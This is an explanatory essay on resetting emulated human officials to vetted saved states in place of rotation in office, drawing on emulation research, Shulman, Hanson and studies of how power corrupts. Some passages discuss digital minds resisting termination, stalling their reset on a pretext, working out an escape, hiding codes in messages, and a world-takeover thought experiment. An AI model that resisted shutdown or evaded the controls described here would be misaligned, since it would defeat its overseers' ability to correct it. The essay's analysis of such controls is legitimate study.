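# Resetting emulated officials to a vetted earlier state instead of rotating them out of office

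## Emulated officials, saved states and rotation in office

A whole brain emulation is a hypothetical program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one. If somebody did, its operators could save it, copy it, and later run it again from the saved point, as they can with other software. Several writers have proposed using this ability on emulations that hold public power. The official would return at regular intervals to an earlier state that examiners had tested and approved, so that the changes caused by holding power could not build up. Human governments address the same danger partly through rotation in office, which means replacing officeholders with different people at set times, and the proposal is easiest to understand as a substitute for it.

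### A mind that runs as software

Emulation is a stricter standard than simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines a simulation as a model that gives the same outputs as the original system for the same inputs. An emulation must also produce those outputs through the same internal causes, at whatever level of biological detail its builders have chosen. The report gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make up an answer, whereas an emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none. The difference matters for public office because officials with real power face new situations, where an imitation of an honest person may fail even if it holds up in familiar ones.

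Suppose a government inspectorate checks laboratories for banned weapons research, and its chief inspector is an emulation of a woman with a long, clean record in that work. She remembers her life up to the day technicians scanned her brain. She reads files, questions laboratory directors by video and decides where her staff will go next. She serves for what she experiences as a year, and the operators then restore her to the state in which she took office.

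The operators restore a snapshot, which is a complete saved state of the emulation at one moment. For a brain, that state is mainly the pattern and strength of the connections between its neurons. The chief inspector would not notice being paused. If the operators stop the program in the middle of a sentence and start it again a week later, she finishes the sentence. If they load one snapshot on two sets of machines, there are two chief inspectors who both remember the appointment, and they begin to differ as soon as their experiences do. Restoring her means running the snapshot again after she has lived on past it. A chief inspector restored from the snapshot of her first morning knows nothing of the year that followed, including the cases she closed and the favours she came to expect. A vetted snapshot is one that examiners have approved for office after testing its character and loyalties.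 A reset ends the official's current run and starts a new one from a vetted snapshot.

Operators could also change the speed at which she runs. Subjective time is time as the emulation experiences it, and it passes faster or slower than calendar time depending on how quickly the machines simulate her brain. The maximum speed is uncertain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum essay by the user djbinder, puts it at about five times human speed with current connections between processors, because all the processors have to synchronise before the simulation can advance by another tenth of a millisecond of brain time. At that speed, the chief inspector would experience a full year in office in 73 calendar days. Her experiences might make her less fit for office, so the reset interval, the length of service between two resets, has to be measured in subjective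 time.

### How far away the technology is

No one has built a human emulation or a complete emulation of any animal. Building one takes recordings of neurons at work in a living brain, a map of how the neurons connect (a connectome), and a computer model that fits both. Zanichelli and colleagues found that, as of 2025, no team had recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once while distinguishing individual cells. The best recordings of the roundworm *C. elegans* covered roughly half of its 300 or so neurons. Complete connectomes existed only for small animals such as the worm and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain that anyone had mapped down to single connections was about one cubic millimetre of cortex, some 0.00007 percent of the whole brain. Proofreaders had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in that piece.

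A connectome also leaves out much of what makes an animal behave. In *The cyborg fly*, a preprint of November 2026, Muñoz Arias (2026) ran the wiring diagrams of two entire fruit-fly nervous systems, one female and one male, inside simulated bodies. Each network had about 160,000 neurons. Sugar on the mouthparts made the proboscis extend, and a leg joint stiffened against a push. Neither network could hold the body upright, coordinate six legs or keep a flying body stable, so Muñoz Arias had to add engineered controllers for walking and flight. He also rebuilt another group's simulated fly and found that it navigated by smell using a hand-written rule, to which the network supplied a single number, although its real wiring had seemed responsible. A model can evidently look competent for reasons that have little to do with the brain inside it, and anyone judging an emulated official by her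 conduct would risk being misled in the same way.

Researchers have so far had to give up detail to simulate larger brains. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a 2025 simulation of a mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons, which the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions ran on the supercomputer Fugaku. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, calls a coarse-grained twin of the whole mouse brain feasible within five years. The closest attempt at human scale is a 2024 project at Fudan University in China, which Schons describes with some reservations in *Building Brains on a Computer*. It simulated all 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors for about five minutes of biological time. The researchers had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number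 of connections. The simulation also ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so a chief inspector emulated at that speed would need 120 calendar years to serve one year in office.

Schons, who led the 2025 report, gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for the first human emulation, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and says he could be off by 20 to 50 years. He expects the first emulations to be generic, because builders will have to pool data from many brains. That is a serious problem for emulating officials, because the case for the chief inspector rests on her being a particular woman whose record people know, and a composite brain has no record. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* reports on a review in which Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to digitally copying one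 living person's brain is measuring it well enough, with computing power second. Stanford researchers have still announced a project to build a digital twin of the human brain, and plan to collect the data over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether the twin is feasible or useful. A model that learns from recordings in this way may well end up closer to a simulation than to an emulation.

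An emulated official would also have to be able to learn. Most demonstrations to date, djbinder points out, freeze the connections between neurons. A frozen emulation could respond plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form memories, so a chief inspector emulated this way could not remember yesterday's hearing. A working official would need an emulation that includes the slow rules by which a brain rewires itself over hours and days. These rules are poorly understood, partly because the methods that can resolve single connections destroy the tissue, so each sample can be observed only once. If the builders got the rules slightly wrong, djbinder suggests, the emulation would probably stay coherent but diverge from the original person, much as long-term drug use alters someone's mood, learning and personality. An emulated official could thus change because of an engineering fault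 as well as from holding power. Restoring a snapshot would undo both kinds of change, but the fault would start to change the official again in the next run.

### Why anyone would give emulations public power

Saved states are attractive because one trustworthy person could fill a great many posts. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) observed that every copy made from a saved state begins with the same motives and loyalties. An appointments board that examined a saved state through psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the running software would therefore learn something about every copy later made from it, whereas vetting a human candidate yields only one official. Shulman imagined copies staffing whole bureaucracies and police forces, with as many as one copy for every resident. Two countries that distrusted each other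 could also send joint teams of inspectors, with copies from both sides, to verify a treaty on dangerous technology. Copies of the chief inspector could in principle visit a thousand laboratories on the same morning, each using her own judgement.

The speed of emulations strengthens the argument. Shulman expected an economy of emulations to grow very quickly, perhaps doubling every few weeks, and thought that governments might struggle to enforce rules on emulations without emulated police. Human inspectors would be slow compared with the emulations they inspected. Shulman also acknowledged that emulated police could make a totalitarian regime permanent as well as enforce a liberal democratic constitution.

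Most of this is far from feasible for now, according to the figures in the 2026 essay. A single emulation would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 of the H100 chips that AI companies use and cost between $20,000 and $80,000 an hour. At the middle estimate of $40,000, and at five times human speed, a subjective year for the chief inspector would cost about $70 million. All the AI computing in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations. djbinder made these rough calculations with help from an AI model. They assume present-day chips and prices, so they are weak evidence against a proposal about the distant future.

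The essay's other objections do not depend on price. It argues that "the safety case is weak", meaning the hope that emulations of trusted people could help humanity through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the mental work people do). Emulations would probably come too late for that, because djbinder expects that building them will require such AI. The essay also does not accept that an emulated human would deserve more trust than an AI system. It argues that developers can see much more of what goes on inside a language model and will have put far more work into shaping and testing it. A flawed emulation might be in effect "drunk or insane", and even a perfect one might not stay trustworthy in the strange circumstances it would live in. Adding costly emulations to oversight bodies would also gain little public legitimacy when living humans with AI tools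 could do the job.

The essay covers only the first transition to advanced AI, so its point about timing does not apply to a society that already has emulations and must decide which offices they may hold. Its comparison with a well-equipped human official does apply to the chief inspector, and anyone who wanted to appoint her would have to answer it. A reset cannot help with poor fidelity, because the defect would be in the snapshot itself or in the software that runs it. Resets address a different worry, that a sound emulation might go bad in office.

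### Rotation in office

That worry is much older than computers. In classical Athens, the Council of Five Hundred prepared the business of the citizen assembly and supervised many of the city's officials. Athenians chose its members by lot for one-year terms, and no citizen could serve more than twice in his life. A modern case closer to the chief inspector's work is that of J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the United States Federal Bureau of Investigation and its predecessor for 48 years, until he died in 1972. In 1976 Congress limited the bureau's directors to a single ten-year term.

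Rotation has several functions, including sharing power among more people, but the relevant one here is limiting how long officials can stay in office after they change for the worse. Selectors can only judge an official as she is when they appoint her. Years of deference, secret information and useful friendships may turn her into someone they would have refused. This report uses "drift" to mean a change in an official's values, loyalties or judgement since the operators took the snapshot. Rotation doesn't require anyone to measure drift. Officials must leave by a set date whether or not they have changed, so some excellent people leave along with those who have changed for the worse.

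There is little choice but to replace human officials, since nobody can undo the effects of ten years in power on a person. An emulated official could be reset instead. When the chief inspector's year ended, a different person could take over her post, as in Athens, or the operators could load her vetted snapshot, as the proposal suggests. She would then start the job again with the skills and character that the examiners approved, and without any changes the year had caused in her.

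## The proposals and the steps of a reset

Nobody seems to have published a full constitutional design for an office like the chief inspector's, with rules for who tests her, how long she serves and what she may learn about the terms she cannot remember. Anyone who wants one has to assemble it from three short discussions, which have different purposes. Only one deals with public officials at any length. The three are also not fully independent, since Shulman wrote one and co-wrote another.

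### Staff who leave before they can change

Shulman was mainly interested in economic competition. He expected emulations to form "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members would accept deletion for the sake of shared aims. He thought such groups would outcompete emulations who cared about their own survival. An employer could save a worker at her most alert, start a copy from that state for each short job and delete the copy when she finished, so tiredness and boredom would never slow the work. Shulman guessed that this might multiply output severalfold for work that takes less than about an hour.

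The same practice would help with trust. If each copy of a tested state consents to deletion after a limited time, and a fresh copy takes over, no copy serves long enough to move very far from her original loyalties. Shulman expected this to prevent "ideological drift" in emulated bureaucracies, police forces and armies. He did not say how long a copy would serve, beyond "a short period of work", or what her replacement would learn about unfinished business. He was forecasting what such groups could do, for good or ill, more than recommending it, but he hoped that emulations chosen for good character could use these methods to coordinate and so avoid a race in which competitors altered their own minds in increasingly risky ways.

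Shulman's treaty inspectors would need resets for another reason. A thorough inspector would learn a great deal about a rival country's defences, so the rival would have good grounds for keeping her out. He proposed regularly reverting inspectors to saved states so that nothing they learned could help an attack. They could send only short, public messages, because a long message might hide a code, and each would have her own means of alerting the world to a violation.

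A reset that protects secrets has almost the opposite requirements from one that prevents drift. An ordinary inspectorate wants the restored official to know as much as possible about her open cases, whereas a treaty inspectorate wants her to know little more than whether the site passed. The operators would also have to reset her before she left the site, even if she had served for only a day. They could not keep a copy of her from the end of the visit, because the copy would know the secrets too.

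### A scientist reset every hour

The shortest interval between resets comes from a thought experiment in an online discussion of how to make a powerful artificial intelligence safe. Operators emulate a "Gandhi-Einstein", a brilliant and highly ethical scientist, run him at very high speed and give him the mission of taking over the world and making it safe. After every subjective hour, they reset him to his original state. He can pass on anything he likes to his next run, as long as he puts it in a virtual book or library.

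The idea has some appeal as an alternative to a newly designed AI, because a human mind is less likely to misunderstand people's instructions and an hour leaves little time for power to corrupt it. But the scientist holds no public office and answers to nobody, so the thought experiment describes a seizure of power, though hopefully a benign one, and offers little guidance on how to govern.

In an hour, he could read only 15,000 words at 250 words a minute, even if he did nothing else, so he would have to rely on summaries of a larger library without time to check them. A subjective week would be more practical, but it would give him more time to change, and perhaps to decide not to go back. Operators could instead reset a small community of scholars together, which would at least give him colleagues to criticise his ideas.

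### Fresh judges and supervised specialists

Shulman returned to the subject with Finnveden and Riedel in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They examined whether artificial general intelligence would make it possible to build institutions that pursue chosen goals for millions of years, partly because unscrupulous people might use such stability to keep one set of values in power permanently. They focused mostly on newly designed AI systems, which they expect to arrive before emulations, but they apply some of their methods to emulations too.

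In their account, learning may cause values to drift. Anyone who acts in the world has to learn new facts and adjust her habits, and if her values are spread through those habits, as human values seem to be, these changes may shift her values too. For an unclear or high-stakes case, the institution could therefore start a judge from the original state and tell her only what the case requires. The choice or order of facts might still sway her, so the institution could start several copies of the judge, give each a different summary, and have them compare their conclusions and advise on how to brief further copies. A verdict that depended on the order of the arguments would be a sign that something had gone wrong.

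*AGI and Lock-in* is more cautious about longer work and warns that "constantly resetting every system isn't compatible with acting competently in the world". It proposes frequent resets for tasks that need little background. A researcher who has to think about one problem for a long time would keep her memory, but copies with less exposure to the problem would approve each new design, and examiners would keep testing her loyalty.

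This is a good reason for the inspectorate to avoid a single reset interval. A copy who spends a day checking seals and stock lists would lose little by going back to the snapshot every evening, but one who is tracing a laboratory's hidden suppliers through two years of invoices could not reset that often. Her office would have to rely on supervision for most of the investigation.

### Hanson's reply

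Robin Hanson, an economist who has written about emulations since the 1990s, answered the 2010 paper in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011). He argued against the prediction that superorganisms would grow to the size of a civilisation, but several of his points also apply to public offices staffed from one saved state.

The most serious objection is about specialisation. Copies who do different jobs adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into a single mind. An organisation that keeps returning to one central version could therefore lose much of its capacity to innovate. The version that does best on average may also be much worse at each job than a specialist. An inspectorate that covers nuclear, chemical and biological sites would probably need three vetted snapshots and three rounds of testing. Hanson accepts, in a note added to the post, that workers who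 do a similar range of tasks would naturally be copies of one highly trained emulation. His objection therefore limits how many kinds of job one snapshot can fill, but it is a much weaker argument against resets within a single specialised office.

He also doubts that anyone can separate a large mind's values neatly from the rest of it, and expects that finding and removing differences in values could be expensive. A simple reset avoids some of this work because the operators restore the whole mind without finding out what has changed. They still have to do the work when they approve the first snapshot and any later one. Hanson also suspects that evolution and culture have already made people about as loyal to their teams as they can be without losing something else, such as mental agility. A board that selected for extreme loyalty might therefore get rather unintelligent officials.

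Hanson prefers property rights, contracts and trade, which already coordinate people who don't share values. An emulation could agree to the terms of her life before anyone created her, including the conditions under which it would end. This works less well for the chief inspector, because contracts depend on courts and police, and those are among the offices where drift would be most dangerous. Prior agreement could still give the reset a legal basis. The woman could agree to a one-year term before technicians took the snapshot, and every copy would remember agreeing.

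### One full cycle

A reset ends one run, called the predecessor, and replaces it with another run from the same snapshot, called the successor. A complete cycle for the chief inspector has nine steps: choose the person, test her, save her, install her, let her serve, stop her, restore the snapshot, brief the successor and resume work.

The appointments board has to choose somebody with a good record who also accepts, before the scan, that each of her runs in office will end after a year. Many sensible people would refuse. A bad choice would do more harm than a bad human appointment, since every copy would have the same faults in every term.

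If examiners put the candidate herself through weeks of staged bribes and threats, she would take office as someone who had lived through them. They would do better to save her first, test copies, and approve the saved state, which the tests have not affected. The tests can still miss something, because nobody can stage every situation that a year in office might bring. Accidental damage to the file is a smaller worry, because digital error correction and copies kept in several places can preserve it almost indefinitely. Somebody could still replace the file on purpose, so the inspectorate would need a digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from the whole file, to check that the state it loads is the one the examiners approved.

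To install the emulated official, the operators start a run from the snapshot, tell her the date and give her the powers of the office, such as access to files and the authority to order a search. Those powers have to belong to the office rather than to a particular run. Otherwise, a predecessor could keep using her passwords after her term, or a stray second copy could issue orders.

An emulated official may change faster than the board expected while she is serving. The reset at the end of the year will restore her to her earlier state, but it will leave her decisions in place. If she spends her last month appointing friends to run the regional offices, they will still hold those posts after the reset. Several copies serving together could also come into conflict because, like people, each would care about its own happiness in particular. For example, twelve copies of a chief inspector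 might all want the same promotion.

Stopping the chief inspector could be the hardest step. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a society in which most emulations are temporary copies whose operators delete them after a short task, and he does not expect them to resist. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review in Reason, calls this a "huge potential source of conflict" because each copy would be a fully aware person with her own identity. As a safeguard, the review mentions giving a copy only enough energy and computing time for her task, which would leave her little chance to work out an escape. But the chief inspector has a year, a staff and the power to search buildings, possibly including the one that houses her own machines. She might also have a respectable reason for delay, such as an investigation two weeks from its end, and operators who agree once will find it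 harder to refuse the next time.

Restoring the snapshot repeats the installation, with the added danger that the predecessor may still be running. The successor then needs a handover record, the official material that tells her what happened before the reset. The record may omit something important, or a predecessor may have slanted it to protect a favourite policy. The office could borrow the method used for fresh judges and give several copies of the successor different accounts of the same year, to see whether they reach the same view of that year.

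When the official resumes work after a reset, she has no memory of the past year, but everyone else does. A laboratory director who has learned which excuses she accepts can reuse the best one, and she will not recognize it.

### Fixed and moving baselines

So far the chief inspector has had a fixed baseline, meaning the operators always return her to the same original snapshot. With a moving baseline, examiners test her after each term and, if she passes, save her current state as the new snapshot. Shulman described something similar for ordinary workers. Where a job required background knowledge, a copy would learn it first, and the employer would take a new snapshot to use for the rest of the work. An official who passed every test under a moving baseline would never lose memories to a reset. Her service would look much like a normal career with regular examinations, except that the operators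 could undo the latest term if she failed.

Small changes can add up even if each one passes the examiners' test. Suppose the chief inspector decides how much warning a laboratory gets before a visit, and her original snapshot would give two days. The examiners cannot expect identical answers every year, so they pass her if her answer is within one day of the last approved snapshot's. She gives three days after her first term, four after her second and twelve after her tenth. She has passed every test, but laboratories now have time to empty their storerooms before she visits.

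If each test allows a change of up to *d*, changes in the same direction can add up to *n* × *d* over *n* terms. Changes in random directions partly cancel out, so steps of size *d* would typically add up to about √*n* × *d*. After 25 terms, the total could reach 25*d* if the changes all went in the same direction, but would typically be about 5*d* if their directions were random. Change in a single direction is the greater worry for officials, because the pressures of an office are likely to be similar from one year to the next.

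A large change could also get past the examiners. If one term in ten corrupted the official and the examiners missed one such case in twenty, the chance of a missed corruption would be 0.5 percent per term, or about 9.5 percent over 20 terms. A corrupted run lasts at most one term under a fixed baseline, but under a moving baseline the corruption enters the new snapshot. Examiners who compare the official only with that snapshot will treat the corruption as normal.

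The examiners could compare her with the original every time. In the example, she would then fail after her second term, when she reached four days. But a good official should also differ from her original snapshot because she has learned the job, so the examiners would have to separate learning from drift. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests giving a less-informed copy an accurate summary of what the experienced one wants to do, and seeing whether the copy recognises a breach of a rule she never wanted broken. Examiners who study the same material may change too, so the institution might also have to reset them.

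A fixed baseline prevents this accumulation but grows out of date. If the chief inspector needs a week to read about each earlier term, she will spend half of her 27th term reading. At five times human speed, that term would begin only about five years after her appointment. Shorter records would save time, but somebody would have to decide what to leave out. Even information she needs for her work can also shift her values, so after catching up on 26 years she may no longer be quite the person the examiners approved.

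A possible compromise follows a suggestion that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make for research and engineering skills, which is to find the smallest change to a trusted system that would supply the skill and then test the result. The inspectorate could take a copy of the original snapshot, give her a month's course in new laws and methods, test her and save that state for use in office. The next revision would start from the original again, with a new course. Mistakes in one revision would not carry over into the next unless the course repeated them, but the course would grow longer as the original became more outdated.

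### Resetting an office all at once or in groups

An office with twelve copies of the chief inspector could reset all of them on the same day, or one each month. The United States Senate staggers its elections in a similar way, with about a third of its seats up every two years, so most senators stay on each time. With one reset a month, the inspectorate would always have some copies who remembered recent cases and some fresh from the snapshot. The fresh copies could supervise the experienced ones, which is the kind of check that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend for work that needs a long memory.

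The experienced copies could also pass on their bad habits. If eleven of them believe that a certain company deserves gentle treatment, the twelfth will probably hear about it in her first week from colleagues she has good reason to trust. That belief could survive for decades even though no copy served for more than a year. A simultaneous reset would stop copies from passing on such beliefs, except through the handover record. But it would also leave the whole office without memories of its recent work, on a date that outsiders, including a laboratory with something to hide, could predict and plan around.

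A domestic inspectorate may do best to stagger the resets and keep a few fresh copies apart from the others to review decisions independently. But with treaty inspectors, all the copies who learned a site's secrets would have to be reset before any of them left, since one who kept her memory could tell the rest.

### Erasing, archiving or retiring the predecessor

Shulman assumes that the operators delete the predecessor. They could instead archive her by saving her final state without running it. Investigators who later suspected a bribe could then restart her and ask about it. But the archive would also preserve whatever the reset was meant to remove, and anyone who gained control of it could bring back a corrupted chief inspector.

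The operators could also let her retire and go on living as a private person without her powers, which would give her less reason to resist the end of her term. Letting her live on may also matter morally, since *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems for human minds. Retirement would be expensive, because after 30 terms there would be 30 retired chief inspectors needing machines to run on. Each would know confidential information about the office and, having started from the same snapshot as the current chief inspector, would have an unusually good idea of how to persuade her. A retired treaty inspector would probably have to spend her retirement in the country she had inspected, because she would still know the secrets of the sites she had visited.

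## How power changes people, and which changes a reset removes

An inspectorate would have reason to reset its chief inspector only if holding office made her worse and a reset made her better again. The case for resets depends on some version of the nineteenth-century historian Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt. That remark can mean at least four things, and a reset deals with only one of them.

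Suppose the chief inspector begins to ignore gaps in the records of an old friend's laboratory. The office may have attracted a corrupt person who wanted the post so she could do favours for friends. It may have revealed a long-standing weakness for her friends that she previously had little power to act on. Having authority may have made her careless about the rules from her first day. Or she may have been scrupulous at first and changed gradually over years in which hardly anyone contradicted her.

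Restoring the snapshot would undo the gradual change, because the operators took the snapshot before that change happened. It would not remove an old ambition or weakness, since the snapshot contains both. The immediate effect of authority would end with the predecessor's run and return as soon as the successor received her powers. If the misconduct comes from her ambition, her weakness for friends or the immediate effect of authority, it could recur every year even if the inspectorate resets her annually.

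### Who wants the job

It is often hard to tell whether power has changed people or attracted the wrong ones. If senior managers cheat more than their juniors, promotion may have led them to cheat, or cheats may be good at getting promoted. The question matters more for an emulated office because the board chooses a person once and then keeps her.

The post might deter some people who crave power, because each of their runs would end after a year. But others might be attracted by the prospect of a thousand copies of themselves inspecting every laboratory in the country for the next century. There is no evidence about which reaction would be more common.

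### Leaders and other people's money

Researchers can separate the effects of power from the traits of people who seek it by assigning power at random. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports two such experiments, both with students at a Swiss business school.

In the first, they made 162 students leaders and gave each of them either one follower or three. The followers sat in the same room, but nobody knew who was matched with whom. Each leader made one decision about money. With one follower, a leader who changed nothing received 220 points and the follower received 190. The leader could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take an extra 50 points at a cost of 60 to the follower. Some leaders could also take 150 points at a total cost of 180 to their followers. Every selfish choice therefore reduced the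 group's total.

Leaders with one follower and three options had a 39 percent chance of choosing selfishly, according to the researchers' statistical model. The chance was 61 percent with three followers, 59 percent with the fourth option and 78 percent with both. The exercise took about 15 minutes, so no proposed reset interval would be short enough to prevent such an effect.

The students' characters may not have changed in those 15 minutes. As Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge, the same total loss does less harm to each person when three followers share it, and that may have made the selfish choice feel less cruel. The fourth option also tripled the possible gain, and a student who would turn down 50 points might accept 150 without any change in character. Resets would not remove this kind of temptation either, because the chief inspector's successor would receive the same offers she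 did.

The second experiment lasted longer and set a standard that the leaders could then break. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked all the students what a responsible leader would choose. About 97 percent picked either the default split or the generous one, and the researchers told everybody the result. Then 168 leaders made 15 decisions each, in three stages of five. They all began with one follower and three options. The researchers chose 72 of them at random to receive two more followers in the second stage and a fourth, very selfish option in the third. The other 96 kept one follower and three options throughout.

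Most leaders broke the standard they had just endorsed. Excluding the few who had called the selfish choice responsible, 81 percent of leaders with extra power chose selfishly at least once in the last two stages, compared with 53 percent of leaders without it. Extra power clearly made a difference, but most leaders with very little power also chose selfishly at least once.

Bendahan and colleagues designed the three stages to show corruption growing over time. For leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 percent to 25 percent and then to 39 percent. For leaders whose power stayed small, it stayed between 13 and 15 percent, with no sign of getting worse over the 15 rounds. But because the first group gained power at every stage, the experiment cannot show whether they would have become worse just from holding a large amount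 of power for longer.

An official's conduct could deteriorate in the same way without any change in her character. If the chief inspector gains control of another budget each year, she may do more improper favours simply because she has the means. Outsiders would probably describe this as drift, but a reset would make little difference, because the restored version would inherit the budgets.

These leaders were all students, about 21 years old on average, who played anonymously for modest sums with no risk of punishment, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often an experienced inspector under supervision would misbehave. But the results suggest that limiting an official's powers can work where resets cannot. Among leaders with three followers, those without the fourth option were 17 percentage points less likely to choose selfishly. Bendahan and colleagues therefore recommend that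 organisations limit their leaders' discretion.

### Faults that show only in office

A few weeks before the second experiment, the students filled in a personality questionnaire that measured honesty. The more honest leaders made fewer selfish choices at the start. But the researchers found no sign that honesty protected leaders from the effect of gaining power, although they had expected it to. An appointments board that chose the most honest candidate might therefore start with a better official and still see her conduct worsen once she had more authority.

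The researchers also measured testosterone in the students' saliva. Gaining power increased selfish choices more than twice as steeply among leaders with high testosterone as among those with low testosterone. This finding is less certain than the main effect of power because it depends on comparing small groups within a sample of 168. Testosterone levels changed little between two measurements some weeks apart, so they resemble a lasting trait, but they had little effect on conduct until the leader gained power. A faithful emulation would have to reproduce the effects of the chief inspector's hormones on her brain. If those effects made her vulnerable to power, her successors would be equally vulnerable.

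Her clean record gives only limited reassurance about such faults, because it shows how she behaved with the powers she had at the time, under superiors who could overrule her. She may never have had a chance to find out how she would behave as head of the whole inspectorate.

A trait that looks permanent can also change within minutes. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes a study in which researchers told 206 people that they had scored best on leadership tasks. They told half that they would be the boss in a group task, controlling their subordinates and the rewards. The others expected to share control equally. The researchers measured narcissism with a standard questionnaire and concluded that power had increased it.

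If a promotion can do this, a snapshot taken before the chief inspector's appointment would show a somewhat more modest woman than the one who takes office. Examiners who gave her a personality test without telling her about the job would miss the difference. Each successor started from that snapshot would change in the same way, because she would learn on her first morning that she was in charge.

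### Why authority might act so quickly

The most influential explanation comes from Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson's *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (2003). People with power enjoy more rewards and freedom, so they pursue what they want. They feel better, pay more attention to possible rewards, think more quickly and automatically, and act with less restraint. People without power face more threats, punishments and social constraints, so they hold back. This mechanism depends on a person's current circumstances and doesn't take years to operate. The chief inspector's successor would be in the same circumstances as her predecessor.

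*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis, tested the explanation by combining two decades of research, covering 813 separate samples and 269,534 participants. The results supported the theory overall. Power was linked more strongly to the pursuit of rewards than powerlessness was to caution, and power affected behaviour mostly through people's feelings. Psychologists had long assumed that power mainly alters how people think, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), an account of the same research.

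But this is a theory of boldness, and a bold official is not necessarily corrupt. When a laboratory is hiding a weapon, the public may want a chief inspector who speaks first and moves quickly. Studies that look more directly at good and bad conduct have mixed results. *Differentiating the Effects of Power and Status on Unethical Behavior* (2023), a meta-analysis of 132 samples, found more unethical behaviour among people with more power, but less among people with more status, meaning respect from others. If the relationship is causal, an inspectorate would do well to avoid giving sweeping powers to a chief whom nobody respects.

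In *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, Zhu, He and Sun (2024) combined 106 results from studies with 14,871 participants in total. "State power" here means a temporary feeling of power, which psychologists can produce in a laboratory, not the power of governments. On average, it had no significant effect on whether people helped others. The effect varied with whether other people could see the behaviour and with the kind of appeal for help. Power does not seem to make everyone less kind as soon as they receive it, so an honest official might stay honest.

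Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, combined results from 245 samples and found that how powerful people felt explained their behaviour better than their formal power did. Formal power made people bolder when it made them feel powerful, but it also directly made them more restrained, perhaps because a real position brings duties that an imagined one lacks. The link between feeling powerful and acting boldly was stronger where people were more accepting of unequal power.

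An immediate effect of power could become gradual if it depends on how powerful an official feels, since that feeling can grow over time. The chief inspector's legal powers may be the same in December as in January, but by December she has seen hundreds of people give way to her. A reset would remove those memories and return her sense of power to what it was on her first morning. However, her staff would still remember how to defer to her, so the reset inspector might come to feel powerful in weeks rather than the months it took the first time.

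### A famous finding that did not hold up

Some of the best-known evidence on the immediate effects of power has held up poorly. In 2006, Adam Galinsky and colleagues reported that power made people worse at seeing things from other people's points of view. In one experiment, participants wrote about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them, and then drew a letter E on their own foreheads. Those who wrote about having power were more likely to draw it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them.

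Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the experiment in person and ran modified versions online in the United States and Britain. The estimate was in the predicted direction only for the American online sample. The overall odds ratio was 0.85, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33. A ratio of 1 would mean power made no difference, so the results are compatible with no effect or a modest effect in either direction.

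A larger project called Many Labs 3 repeated another experiment from the same 2006 paper with almost 3,000 participants. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the attempt as a failure. The original difference between the groups was 0.77 standard deviations, which is large for a psychological experiment, and the replication found a difference of 0.03.

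These failures mainly weaken the evidence from experiments in which people remember or imagine having power. Bendahan and colleagues had already criticised that method, partly because participants may guess what the researchers hope to see. In their own study, leaders controlled real money. The board would have fairly good reason to expect a new chief inspector to become bolder and face stronger temptations, but much less reason to expect her to stop understanding other people.

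### Slow change

There is much less evidence about gradual change, although the proposal depends on it. Researchers can't randomly assign people to run a government agency for ten years and compare them with those who weren't chosen. Athens chose its councillors by lot, but they served only a year at a time, and nobody measured their characters before and after.

It is hard to tell from real careers how power changes people. Any change in J. Edgar Hoover over his 48 years in charge could also have come from old age, a changing country or his growing store of secret files. Officials who hold power for decades may also have been the most determined to keep it from the start, so they could differ from newcomers even if nobody had changed.

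The best-known attempt to describe the slow process is "hubris syndrome", which David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed in 2009. They examined the American presidents and British prime ministers of the previous hundred years and argued that some had acquired something like a personality disorder in office, with symptoms such as excessive confidence and contempt for advice. It usually faded after they lost power. This is close to what supporters of resets fear. But Owen and Davidson used biographical evidence about a few very unusual people, and had no comparison group of similar people who never held office.

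If the syndrome fades after people leave office, a reset may be more drastic than necessary. A long break from power might restore the chief inspector's judgement and let her keep her memories. Nobody knows how long the break would have to be, or whether she would recover as completely after a second or third term.

### Pressures peculiar to emulations

An emulated official might also change for reasons mostly unrelated to power. In the online discussion of the scientist whose operators reset him every hour, several participants worried about boredom, the total lack of personal freedom and the effects of isolation on a mind without equals. One thought such a mind would be especially dangerous if it could modify itself. These are guesses, but reasonable ones, since people in long isolation often suffer badly. A reset would remove the accumulated effects of loneliness, but the successor would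 become lonely for the same reasons.

Another participant asked how anyone could know that an hour was short enough to prevent a change in values. The reply was that people with stable, thoughtful personalities don't usually change their values within an hour if their surroundings are also stable. That seems right for an ordinary hour, but every run of this scientist begins with the news that he has a chance to take over the world. Bendahan's students started behaving differently after only 15 minutes, with only a few dollars at stake. An hourly reset would protect the scientist from slow changes but expose him to that first moment of power thousands of times.

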